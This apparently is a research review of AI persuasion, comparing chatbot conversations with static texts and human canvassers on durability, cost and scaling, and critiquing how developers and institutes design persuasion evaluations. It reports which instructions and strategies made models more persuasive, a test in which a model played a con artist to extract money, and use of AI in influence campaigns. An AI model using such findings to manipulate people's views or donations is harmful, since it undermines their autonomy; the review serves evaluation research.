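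| | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

At the follow-up, the AI was still 1.5 percentage points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4). The AI retained 14% of its effect, compared with 5% for the humans, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that a larger share of the AI's effect lasts. The interval for the AI alone implies that it retained between 3% and 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, although people returned at similar rates after talking to an AI or a human.

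The two follow-ups suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of it disappeared every month, only about 1% would remain after five months. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as careless answering or a wish to please the researchers. The follow-up is also some evidence against the idea that the AI beats the slower human persuaders by leaving people too little time to object, since its effect showed no sign of fading faster than theirs.

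In the fundraising experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could again give some of it to the charity. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. But an action can matter even if the attitude behind it fades. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor later loses interest, and a campaign that reaches people the day before an election needs its effect to last only one day.

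### Whether a conversation outlasts a text

Conversation could lose its initial advantage if its effect fades faster than that of text. Hackenburg and colleagues' main results for the British study include the effect after one month for conversation but not for text. By the earlier estimates, GPT-4o's conversation moved people by about 10.1 pp and its text by about 7.2 pp. If both effects faded at the same rate, the advantage of 2.9 pp would shrink to just over 1 pp after a month. If the text instead kept 50% to 59% of its effect, the two would be equally persuasive by then.

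The HPV trial is a rare direct comparison. Sehgal and colleagues asked parents about their intention to vaccinate again after 15 and 45 days. The table shows how many points higher it was than among parents who had received no message:

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Usual-style chatbot | 12.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Short-reply chatbot | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

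After 45 days, only the government materials had a statistically significant effect, but the researchers go too far in concluding that the chatbots' effects did not last. The usual-style chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance (p = .053), and the 2.2-point difference between it and the materials could easily be due to chance (p = .283). The materials retained 44% of their initial effect and the chatbots retained 31% and 35%, so there is no evidence here that the effect of conversation lasts longer than that of text. Because government agencies wrote the materials, the trial also doesn't show how long the effect of AI-written text would have lasted. None of the treatments detectably increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

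In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot's effect was no more durable than that of a teacher's one-way video by either of two measures. Five weeks later, the chatbot retained 57% of its effect on support for the immigration policies and the video retained 56%. Less of the effect remained when the researchers counted the people who supported cheaper college fees for illegal immigrants. That increase fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5 for both treatments, so only 38% of it remained.

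### Talking more than once

Repeated conversations could offset some of the fading. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. The total just after the second conversation is 4 + 10 = 14 points, and it eventually levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7. But if every conversation after the first adds only 5 points, the total is 9 after the second and levels off at about 8.3, so repetition preserves most of the original change without adding to it.

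Some evidence suggests that later conversations are less persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer their answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn money for succeeding. For each question, the study randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or a wrong one.

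People chose the answer that Claude favoured 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. These figures include answers that people would have chosen anyway. Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the humans did not.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they discovered the AI was unreliable. But the human partners also argued for wrong answers and did not lose influence, so unreliability alone does not explain the AI's decline. Claude expressed more conviction than the humans, and people may lose more trust in a partner who is confidently wrong. A chatbot that argues for a housing policy might not lose influence this way, since its users can't check its claims against an answer key.

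A longer study found little change in people's convictions over four weeks. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults hold a ten-turn conversation with the same LLM once a week about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each one, people rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they still held their initial position. Most people's ratings stayed in much the same range from week to week, and those who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so.

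Many people nevertheless reported that the conversations had changed their opinion to some extent, especially those who trusted LLMs more. These reports may be unreliable, or people may have changed their minds about details while keeping their overall position.

The design probably limited persuasion, because during the first three rounds of each conversation the website offered people ready-made replies that encouraged them to challenge the AI, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" People also gave their first conviction rating after the first conversation, so comparing later ratings with that one would miss any change the first conversation caused. Without a control group, the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from changes that would have happened anyway.

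Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust and grow attached to them. Neither the quiz nor the Italian study tests this well, because the researchers chose the conversation partner and the topic. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for a year might respond differently.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Researchers pay people to take part in a survey experiment, but a campaign has to win people's attention before it can persuade them. Chen and colleagues therefore use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Someone who scrolls past an advertisement for a chatbot never receives the chatbot's arguments, however convincing they are.

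Even paid participants don't always finish a conversation, which is the main reason the HPV trial lost more parents from its chatbot groups than from the group that read government materials.

Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos once people had received them. To compare the costs, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and obtained prices for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip:

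| Method | Cost per viewer or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chat, recruited by Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chat, recruited by Meta advertisement with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chat, recruited through the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

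The last column is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading them. For the video, that is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, even if their vote doesn't change.

Chatbots appear cheaper mainly because the researchers made very different assumptions about how well the two experimental results would carry over to real life. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect of 5 percentage points, but that the video would keep only 1% of its own. They had asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, and they used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter:

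$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

If the chatbot keeps its full effect, the video is cheaper as long as it keeps more than about 2% of its own. If both lose the same share of their effect, the video remains about 48 to 74 times cheaper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the people they recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage than those who came from Meta. But someone who chooses to start a conversation probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube advertisement to end, so it may be reasonable to reduce the chatbot's estimated effect by less than the video's.

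Reaching many people is a separate problem. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade only about 5,500 people. The Meta advertisement that offered payment had a larger potential audience, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

### A weaker text with a larger audience

A text can have more influence than a conversation even if it persuades each person less. Suppose a million residents see a post about the housing policy. In one version, the post contains a short argument, which 10% of them read. In the other, it links to a chatbot, and 0.9% have a conversation, as in Chen and colleagues' paid campaign. The effects per person are rounded from the British results for GPT-4o:

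| | Text | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the post | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who read or talk | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| Average change per reader or user | 7 points | 10 points |
| Total change | 700,000 points | 90,000 points |
| Average change per resident | 0.7 points | 0.09 points |

With these figures, the text has nearly eight times the total effect of the chatbot. The text would match the chatbot with 10 / 7 ≈ 1.4 times as many readers as the chatbot has users. If the conversation's effect lasted twice as well, the text would need about 2.9 times as many.

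However, participants in an experiment read more carefully than people scrolling through their phones. If the text moved ordinary readers by only 0.7 points, its total effect would fall to 70,000 points, less than the conversation's. The number of people who read a text attentively therefore matters more than the number who see it.

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that the most widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. Conversation's 41% to 52% advantage in Britain is very small compared with these differences in reach.

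### The missing evidence from outside experiments

Simon notes that the best evidence that AI can persuade people comes from experiments in which researchers pay them to talk to a chatbot. In September 2026, he argued that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether someone uses it to spread propaganda or to help people quit smoking.

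Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument. The AI conversations in their contest with human persuaders lasted around 14 minutes, which is a long time for someone who is unpaid and has no interest in politics. Platforms can also require users to prove who they are, which would make it harder for an AI to approach people.

But persuaders do not always have to recruit an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. Social media users also ask AI systems to settle public arguments. Political campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a housing policy would lower rents is already paying attention, so getting their attention, which was very expensive for Chen and colleagues, costs nothing.

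This reply shows that AI has an audience, but not that it persuades people as strongly as it did in the experiments. The models in the contest were instructed to argue for one side with as much information as possible, whereas an ordinary assistant may present several views. The company that runs the assistant decides which positions it argues for, so widespread use could give more power to AI developers than to the campaigns that buy access to their models.

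The lack of visible effects is also weak evidence that no effects exist. In the housing example, the chatbot changed residents' attitudes by an average of 0.09 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the earlier sample-size formula implies that even a randomised experiment would need about 775,000 people per group to detect such a change reliably. Ordinary opinion polls have far smaller samples and no control group, so they would miss it. They could also miss a much larger effect on the few thousand people who used the chatbot.

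To measure the overall effect, researchers would also need to know what these conversations replace. A resident who asks a chatbot about the housing policy might otherwise have read a misleading leaflet, talked to a neighbour or not thought about it at all. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the opinion they end up with and the one they would have had without it.

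## What evaluations of single texts can and cannot show

To judge whether a model is dangerous, AI developers and government institutes run persuasion evaluations, which test how far the model can change what people believe or do. Two of the best-known developers began with evaluations based largely on single texts, although people mostly use these models in conversation.

### How a static evaluation works

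In a static evaluation, a model writes arguments for a set of positions, and people read them without being able to reply. Evaluators measure either how much readers' attitudes changed or how persuasive readers found the texts.

In April 2024, Anthropic published a test of how much a single argument changes readers' attitudes. It chose 28 topics on which it expected few people to have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. Its Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words, as did human participants competing for a bonus. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. The score was the average rise in support. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, did about as well as the human ones, and newer generations of Claude did better than older ones.

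No group rated these claims twice without reading an argument, so the score may include changes that the arguments did not cause. As a check, Anthropic had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers barely changed their ratings. This check doesn't rule out that people unsure about space ethics changed their ratings just to please the researchers, because people who are certain of a fact have little reason to change theirs. Chen and colleagues add that readers of human-written arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants than readers of AI-written ones. This difference weakens the comparison between AI and humans more than the comparison between Claude models.

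OpenAI relied on ratings instead. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for its model o1, describes four tests:

| Test | What o1 did | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Replied to old posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds | Persuasiveness grades from 1 to 5, given by human raters |
| Political messages | Wrote short social media messages, which people compared with another model's | How often people found o1's message more persuasive |
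| MakeMePay | Played a con artist in a conversation with GPT-4o | How often GPT-4o paid, and how much |
| MakeMeSay | Tried to trick GPT-4o into using a particular word in a conversation | Whether GPT-4o used the word |

On the real forum, the person who wrote the post marks any reply that changed their view. In OpenAI's version, other people graded the replies, so nobody was grading replies to their own opinion. A randomly chosen reply by o1 had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of getting a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI used the description "clear superhuman performance" only for figures above 95% and rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion.

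This kind of percentage does not measure the size of the difference. A model whose replies were always slightly better than human ones would score 100%, even if neither kind changed anyone's mind much.

OpenAI's definition of persuasion risk covered interactive content as well as static text, but the target in both conversational tests was another AI model. In one of them, MakeMePay, o1 tried to get money from GPT-4o, which was told to imagine it had just received $100. The version of o1 with safety measures got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations but took 4% of the available money, or about $15 per payment. The version without them got paid less often (24%) but took 5% of the money, or about $21 per payment. Which version is more manipulative therefore depends on whether one counts payments or dollars.

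It is also unclear whether GPT-4o is as easy to fool as a person. When Anthropic used models in place of human readers, the models' persuasiveness scores did not match human judgements well.

Evaluators need many texts from each model, however they score them. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), 24 models wrote 30 messages each, and 25,982 Americans took part. Even after accounting for the model and the issue, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 pp. With one message per model, two equally persuasive models would typically appear to differ by about 4.8 pp (3.4 × √2) because of the messages they happened to write. With 30 messages each, that falls to about 0.9 pp (4.8 / √30).

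### What developers and institutes test now

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the rules it uses to decide which model abilities could cause severe harm. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes persuasion among its three "tracked categories". OpenAI wrote that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

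In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the categories it was still researching. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or as part of its usage rules.

The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a test of how the model handles emotional reliance among users under 18. The test measures whether replies follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers, not whether they change anyone's opinion. OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models were getting better at carrying out cyberattacks,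 according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's rules cover persuasion again, now under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The definition includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI wrote the framework partly to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the framework serves as the public summary of the company's safety rules under that code.

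OpenAI describes three levels of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

That argument has some force, because a test before release cannot show who will use a model or how many people they will reach. But while monitoring might reveal that a campaign is using a chatbot to promote a housing policy, it would not show how much the conversations changed residents' minds, because nobody asks the residents for their opinion before and after.

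Researchers at Google DeepMind studied harmful manipulation in 2026 experiments that used live conversations with people. They found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Counting suspicious phrases in a model's output is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect on people.

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models mainly in conversation, both in the British study and in the contest with expert persuaders, which its researchers helped run and first published in June 2026. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This kind of test measures an action as well as an opinion. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that it is uncertain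 how many people would choose to have such conversations outside an experiment.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its test covered only single arguments and wrote that it was already studying persuasion over several turns.

### The argument against static-only testing

Chen and colleagues warn that tests of single messages may underestimate how persuasive LLMs can be. The full argument against relying on such tests has three premises and a conclusion:

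1. The uses of AI that cause concern are conversational.
2. Conversation can persuade more than a text.
3. The ratio between the two effects is not constant, so evaluators cannot simply scale up a static score.
4. Therefore, a low static score does not establish that a model is low-risk.

Concern about persuasion in conversation is reasonable because the main AI products are chatbots. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and similar services had 121 million daily users in March 2025. In later work on newer models, they worry that someone could gain control of an assistant people already trust for political information.

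But influence campaigns also use text that doesn't respond to anyone. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used thousands of fake accounts posing as liberal Americans to discourage support for Hillary Clinton. Someone could similarly fill a village's online forum with AI-written comments on the housing policy without replying to any resident. The first premise is therefore true of only some worrying uses.

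The second premise needs only one convincing case, and the British study provides it, even though most other experiments found no clear difference.

The third premise has the weakest direct support. The British ratios, 1.41 for GPT-4o and 1.52 for GPT-4.5, came from separate experiments, and the difference between them may well be due to chance.

The ratio seems to vary more between settings. In the bowel cancer trial, GPT-4.1's ratio for the stool test was only 1.07. If we treat the message's effect as exact, the 90% interval for the difference corresponds to ratios from 0.76 to 1.37, which excludes both British values. Because the trial used a longer text and a different subject, we can't conclude from it that the models themselves have different ratios. Still, the result shows that it is risky to apply a ratio from one experiment to a static score from another.

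Ratios may differ between models partly because static tests usually fix the length of the text. If every model has to write 250 words, a model gains nothing from being able to supply more information, which is one of the most likely sources of persuasion in conversation. In the American experiments, the median number of words that chatbots wrote per conversation rose from 258 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 614 with the models of August 2025 and 757 with those of November.

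In August 2025, the newer chatbots also raised support for cheaper college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Earlier chatbots had done no better than such videos. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to more capable models, but their instructions to the chatbots had also changed, which may explain part of it. Either way, a test limited to 250 words would not detect any improvement that comes from writing more.

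The ratio may also depend on the model's instructions. GPT-5 was almost twice as persuasive when simply told to persuade as when told to use information, so the ratio of its effect to that of the same static message would also be almost twice as high. The instruction might change the effect of static messages written by GPT-5 by the same factor, which would keep the ratio constant, but the experiment did not include any such messages.

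### Two models with the same static score

Suppose an evaluator decides that a model is a concern if its conversations move people by 10 pp or more. The threshold and the results below are invented:

| | Text | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 pp | 9 pp | 1.29 |
| Model B | 7 pp | 11 pp | 1.57 |

Only model B reaches the threshold, but both models have the same static score. Any rule based on that score will therefore either clear both models and miss B, or flag both and wrongly include A.

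Scaling up the single-text score does not settle whether a model passes, because the small gap between the two British ratios is enough to reverse the decision. Both models would pass with GPT-4o's ratio, which gives an estimated conversational effect of 7 × 1.41 ≈ 9.9 pp, but fail with GPT-4.5's, which gives 7 × 1.52 ≈ 10.6 pp.

A conversational test would not necessarily separate the models either. With 1,000 people in the conversation group, 1,000 in the control group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error is about 1.75 pp. The interval would be 7.25 to 10.75 for model A and 9.25 to 12.75 for model B, and both include 10. Adding participants would eventually separate the models, but it would not help in a test of single texts if the texts were equally persuasive.

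### When a low static score is reassuring

The example works because 7 pp is fairly close to 10. If evaluators knew that conversation was never more than 1.6 times as persuasive as text, they could safely clear a model with a static effect of 6 pp, because it could reach at most 9.6 pp in conversation. Whether a low static score establishes low risk therefore depends on how low the score is and how large the ratio can get.

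Nobody knows the largest possible ratio, and results for two models in Britain are too few to estimate it. Users can also improve a model after the evaluation. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the best of several candidate replies, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 percentage points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Choosing among several drafts might also make single texts more persuasive, but a static test of the original model would not show the gain in either format.

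OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats a one-time measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. By that standard, a score of 7 percentage points on a single text shows that the model can move people at least that far under the conditions of the test, but does not rule out 11 points in conversation.

However, the argument shows only that a low static score is not a reason for reassurance. It does not show that a model with a low static score is dangerous, or even that one with a high conversational score is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the outside world. If that is right, even a perfect measure of persuasion in conversation would not fully measure risk.

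### Larger models in each format

Researchers have also used static messages to forecast how persuasive larger models will be. In the study of 24 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by 1.26 pp (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that it learns in training. For a tenfold increase, that is:

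1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 pp

Increasing a model's size from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds about 2.9 percentage points, and adding another 2.9 points takes 700 billion parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion parameters, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion.

The larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because their messages were more often coherent, on topic and in favor of the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for a score of these three qualities, model size no longer had a significant association with persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of static messages to level off soon.

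In the British conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by 1.59 percentage points (1.07 to 2.13) for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. The relationship is logarithmic, so returns diminish in conversation too.

At first sight, size matters more in text (2.9 pp) than in conversation (1.6 pp), but one figure is for parameters and the other for computing power. The British estimates for open models follow a standard rule:

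Computing power ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

If a model has ten times the parameters but learns from the same amount of text, training takes ten times the computing power, and the static result stays at 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in computing power. If the amount of text also grows tenfold, training takes a hundred times the computing power, so the same gain is spread over two tenfold increases, or about 1.45 pp for each. The British study's 1.59 pp is between these values, so the two studies provide no clear evidence that model size matters more in one format than in the other.

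The studies also differ in many other ways. One tested Americans on 10 issues and the other tested Britons on 707. They used different models, trained the open ones differently to make them usable assistants, and had to guess the size of the commercial ones. A fair comparison of messages and conversations would use the same models, the same issues and people from the same population.

Among models whose developers had done their final training, the British study found no reliable effect of model size on persuasion in conversation (0.32 pp per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 2.7 pp more persuasive than Grok 3, although Grok 3 had roughly 12 times the estimated computing power. On the researchers' curve, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.19 pp, less than the 3.50 pp difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

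These results limit what a regulator can conclude from the static forecast. The researchers in the static study forecast that making models larger would not make their messages much more persuasive. They gave the open models the same final training and did not train any model to persuade. A developer could still train a model of the same size to be more persuasive, in text or in conversation.

### What static tests are good for

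Static tests are much cheaper than tests of conversations. Participants finish a short text much faster than a conversation, so researchers can test more models with the same budget. Researchers can also collect all the messages beforehand, so they don't need to run a model during the experiment.

In evaluations of single texts, researchers control exactly what people see. They can check every fact beforehand, remove a harmful message, or change one sentence and measure the effect. In a live conversation, each person gets different words and may see a false claim before anyone can correct it.

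A static test is also easier to repeat. Anthropic published its arguments, so another team could show the same texts to new readers years later. A conversation with a particular model cannot be repeated once the developer changes or withdraws that model. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2024, when it warned that some of its results for o1 might differ slightly from those in an earlier report because it had since updated GPT-4o.

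Static tests are the right way to evaluate posts, adverts and leaflets because they present the text as people will encounter it. Anthropic made this point about social media, where a single argument can reach a very large audience. A campaign that sends every resident the same letter about a housing policy needs to know how persuasive the letter is, which a test of live conversation would not measure.

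In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 4,955 Americans read messages by either GPT-4 or professional political consultants about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 percentage points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Telling GPT-4 to write like a supporter of the reader's own party did not make it significantly more persuasive overall.

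If evaluators measure attitudes and use enough texts, a static test can show how much a model's writing changes people's views, whether it is as persuasive as human writing, and which instructions make it more persuasive. If they collect only ratings, as OpenAI did, they learn which texts people consider persuasive.

Findings from single texts about which instructions make a model more persuasive may not carry over to conversation. In Anthropic's test, models were most persuasive when free to invent facts and sources. In the British conversations, telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information gave it no significant advantage. The models and measures differed, so the format may not explain the different results. The findings on evidence were more consistent, as it worked better than emotional language in Anthropic's texts and better than storytelling in the British conversations.

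A high static score is also more informative than a low one. If a model's texts move people by 12 pp, the model has passed a 10 pp threshold regardless of how persuasive it is in conversation.

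## How to test persuasion in conversation

A model that scores low on single texts may still be persuasive in conversation, and to measure that, evaluators have to let people talk to it. They must also decide what the model argues for, what instructions it gets, whom to compare its users with, how long people talk and what to measure, because each decision affects what the result means.

### Positions and participants

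To estimate how persuasive a model is on policy in general, evaluators should randomly select the positions it argues for from a long list, because results vary between issues. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across the ten issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used only issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. That suited their test of whether a notice weakens persuasion, but their chatbot's 12.6-point shift is probably larger than it would be on randomly chosen issues.

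People's starting opinions also affect what a test can detect. In their second experiment on newer models, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's existing view, so everyone could shift toward the chatbot's position. But this design leaves out people who already agree with a position and have not yet acted on it. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among existing supporters.

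### The model's instructions

Changing the instructions almost doubled GPT-5's persuasiveness, so a test that uses only one set of instructions can badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be. Evaluators who want to know what a skilled campaigner could do with the model should try several sets and report the most persuasive result.

However, the highest of several results is usually partly due to luck. If eight instructions work equally well and each estimate has a standard error of 1 pp, the highest estimate will be about 1.4 pp too high on average. Testing the winning instruction again on new people removes this bias. To measure how well a typical instruction works, evaluators can pick instructions at random, as Hackenburg and colleagues did from a pool of 200 in their first petition experiment.

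A model that refuses to argue will also look unpersuasive, so evaluators should count refusals. Chen and colleagues did so in their first experiment and found none.

### Comparison groups

What a test measures depends on which group evaluators compare with the people who had the persuasive conversation:

| Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A conversation about something unrelated | The persuasive effect |
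| A short text by the same model | The conversational advantage |
| A long text with the same claims | What the exchange adds to the information |
| A conversation with the model's usual instructions | What the instruction to persuade adds |

Giving the control group an unrelated conversation matters most when researchers select people by their first rating. Suppose someone's belief in a conspiracy theory wavers between 40 and 65, and a study accepts only people who rate it at 50 or more. This person gets in only on a day when their belief is high, so their second rating will probably be lower even if nobody persuades them. *Just the facts* randomly assigned each person in the control group one of three unrelated subjects, so the result did not depend on any one of them.

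Testing whether conversation persuades more than text requires a comparison group that reads. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes two experiments that compared a persuasive conversation with an unrelated chat and with a list of the known facts. After the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, the persuasive conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat and by 5.6 points more than the list. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. Conversation had a large advantage over the list, but the list was a weak comparison because it lowered belief by only about 1 point.

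### The length of the conversation

If people can stop when they like, comparing those who talked for a long time with those who stopped early says little about the effect of length. In this invented example, 1,000 people choose between a long and a short conversation, and the length makes no difference to how much anyone changes their mind:

| | Choose long | Choose short | Change in attitude, whatever the length |
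|---|---|---|---|
| 500 open-minded people | 400 | 100 | 12 points |
| 500 people with firm views | 100 | 400 | 2 points |

People who had long conversations moved by an average of (400 × 12 + 100 × 2) / 500 = 10 points, and people who had short ones moved by an average of (100 × 12 + 400 × 2) / 500 = 4 points. Long conversations look 6 points more persuasive only because open-minded people were more likely to choose them. The error can also go the other way if people who are quickly convinced leave early while doubters stay to argue.

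Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimates when they use anything the treatment could have affected to exclude people, group them or adjust the results. Conversation length is clearly one such variable. In the British disclosure experiment, people who knew the chatbot's purpose wrote slightly more messages than people who didn't, but changed their minds half as much.

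To measure the effect of a conversation's length, evaluators can randomly assign each person a maximum of two, five or ten turns. They should then compare the full groups, including people who stopped before reaching their limit. A limit on turns does not control the amount of information, because a reply can have 50 words or 300. Evaluators may therefore need to vary reply length separately. Havin and Kleinman call for experiments of this kind, since the number of arguments varied freely in their Telegram chats.

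Evaluators can also ask for people's opinions after every reply. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, did this while people talked to GPT-5. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest moved a lot early on and then partly moved back. This analysis covered only 84 people, and the repeated questions may have affected their answers. But if the pattern is typical, a single rating at the end misses the moment when the model was most persuasive.

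### Attitudes and actions

A resident who comes to support the housing policy may never write to the council about it, so an evaluation should also measure what people do. The final experiment in the contest between AI and human persuaders measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others had talked to one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group had an unrelated conversation.

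The AI raised giving by 21.3 pp of the bonus (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6). Each percentage point is a penny, so the AI brought in about 15p more per person than the canvassers. The AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is quite uncertain. If the canvassers' true effect was 11.6 pp, the AI's 21.3 pp would be less than twice as large.

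The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6.0 percentage points, and its donors gave more on average, by 12.9 percentage points of the bonus. The average gift is a less reliable measure because it leaves out people who gave nothing, and the conversation affected who gave. For example, if the AI persuaded reluctant people to give only a few pence, their gifts would have lowered its average.

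The experiment doesn't show whether the AI needed a conversation to raise this money, since nobody read a written appeal. With another group that read a letter by Claude, the experiment could have measured the conversational advantage for donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues took the AI's approach from their petition experiments, in which the best way to change attitudes was not the best way to get signatures. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as signing. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the most effective of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. An evaluator who measured only attitudes might therefore have chosen the weakest strategy for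 getting signatures.

The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment. Both estimates are very imprecise because they are based on so few conditions. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.6 to 0.8 and −0.5 to 0.6, respectively, so a moderately strong relationship between attitudes and actions is still possible. But evaluators can't rely on a relationship that two large experiments failed to detect, and should measure actions directly.

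Even these actions require little of people. Someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus after a conversation might not agree to a monthly donation or change their vote.

### Dropout and the analysis plan

People who end the conversation early but still give a second rating should stay in the analysis. Those who leave the study altogether are a bigger problem, because nobody knows what second rating they would have given. If a chatbot annoys its most sceptical users into leaving, the average among the rest will overstate how persuasive it is.

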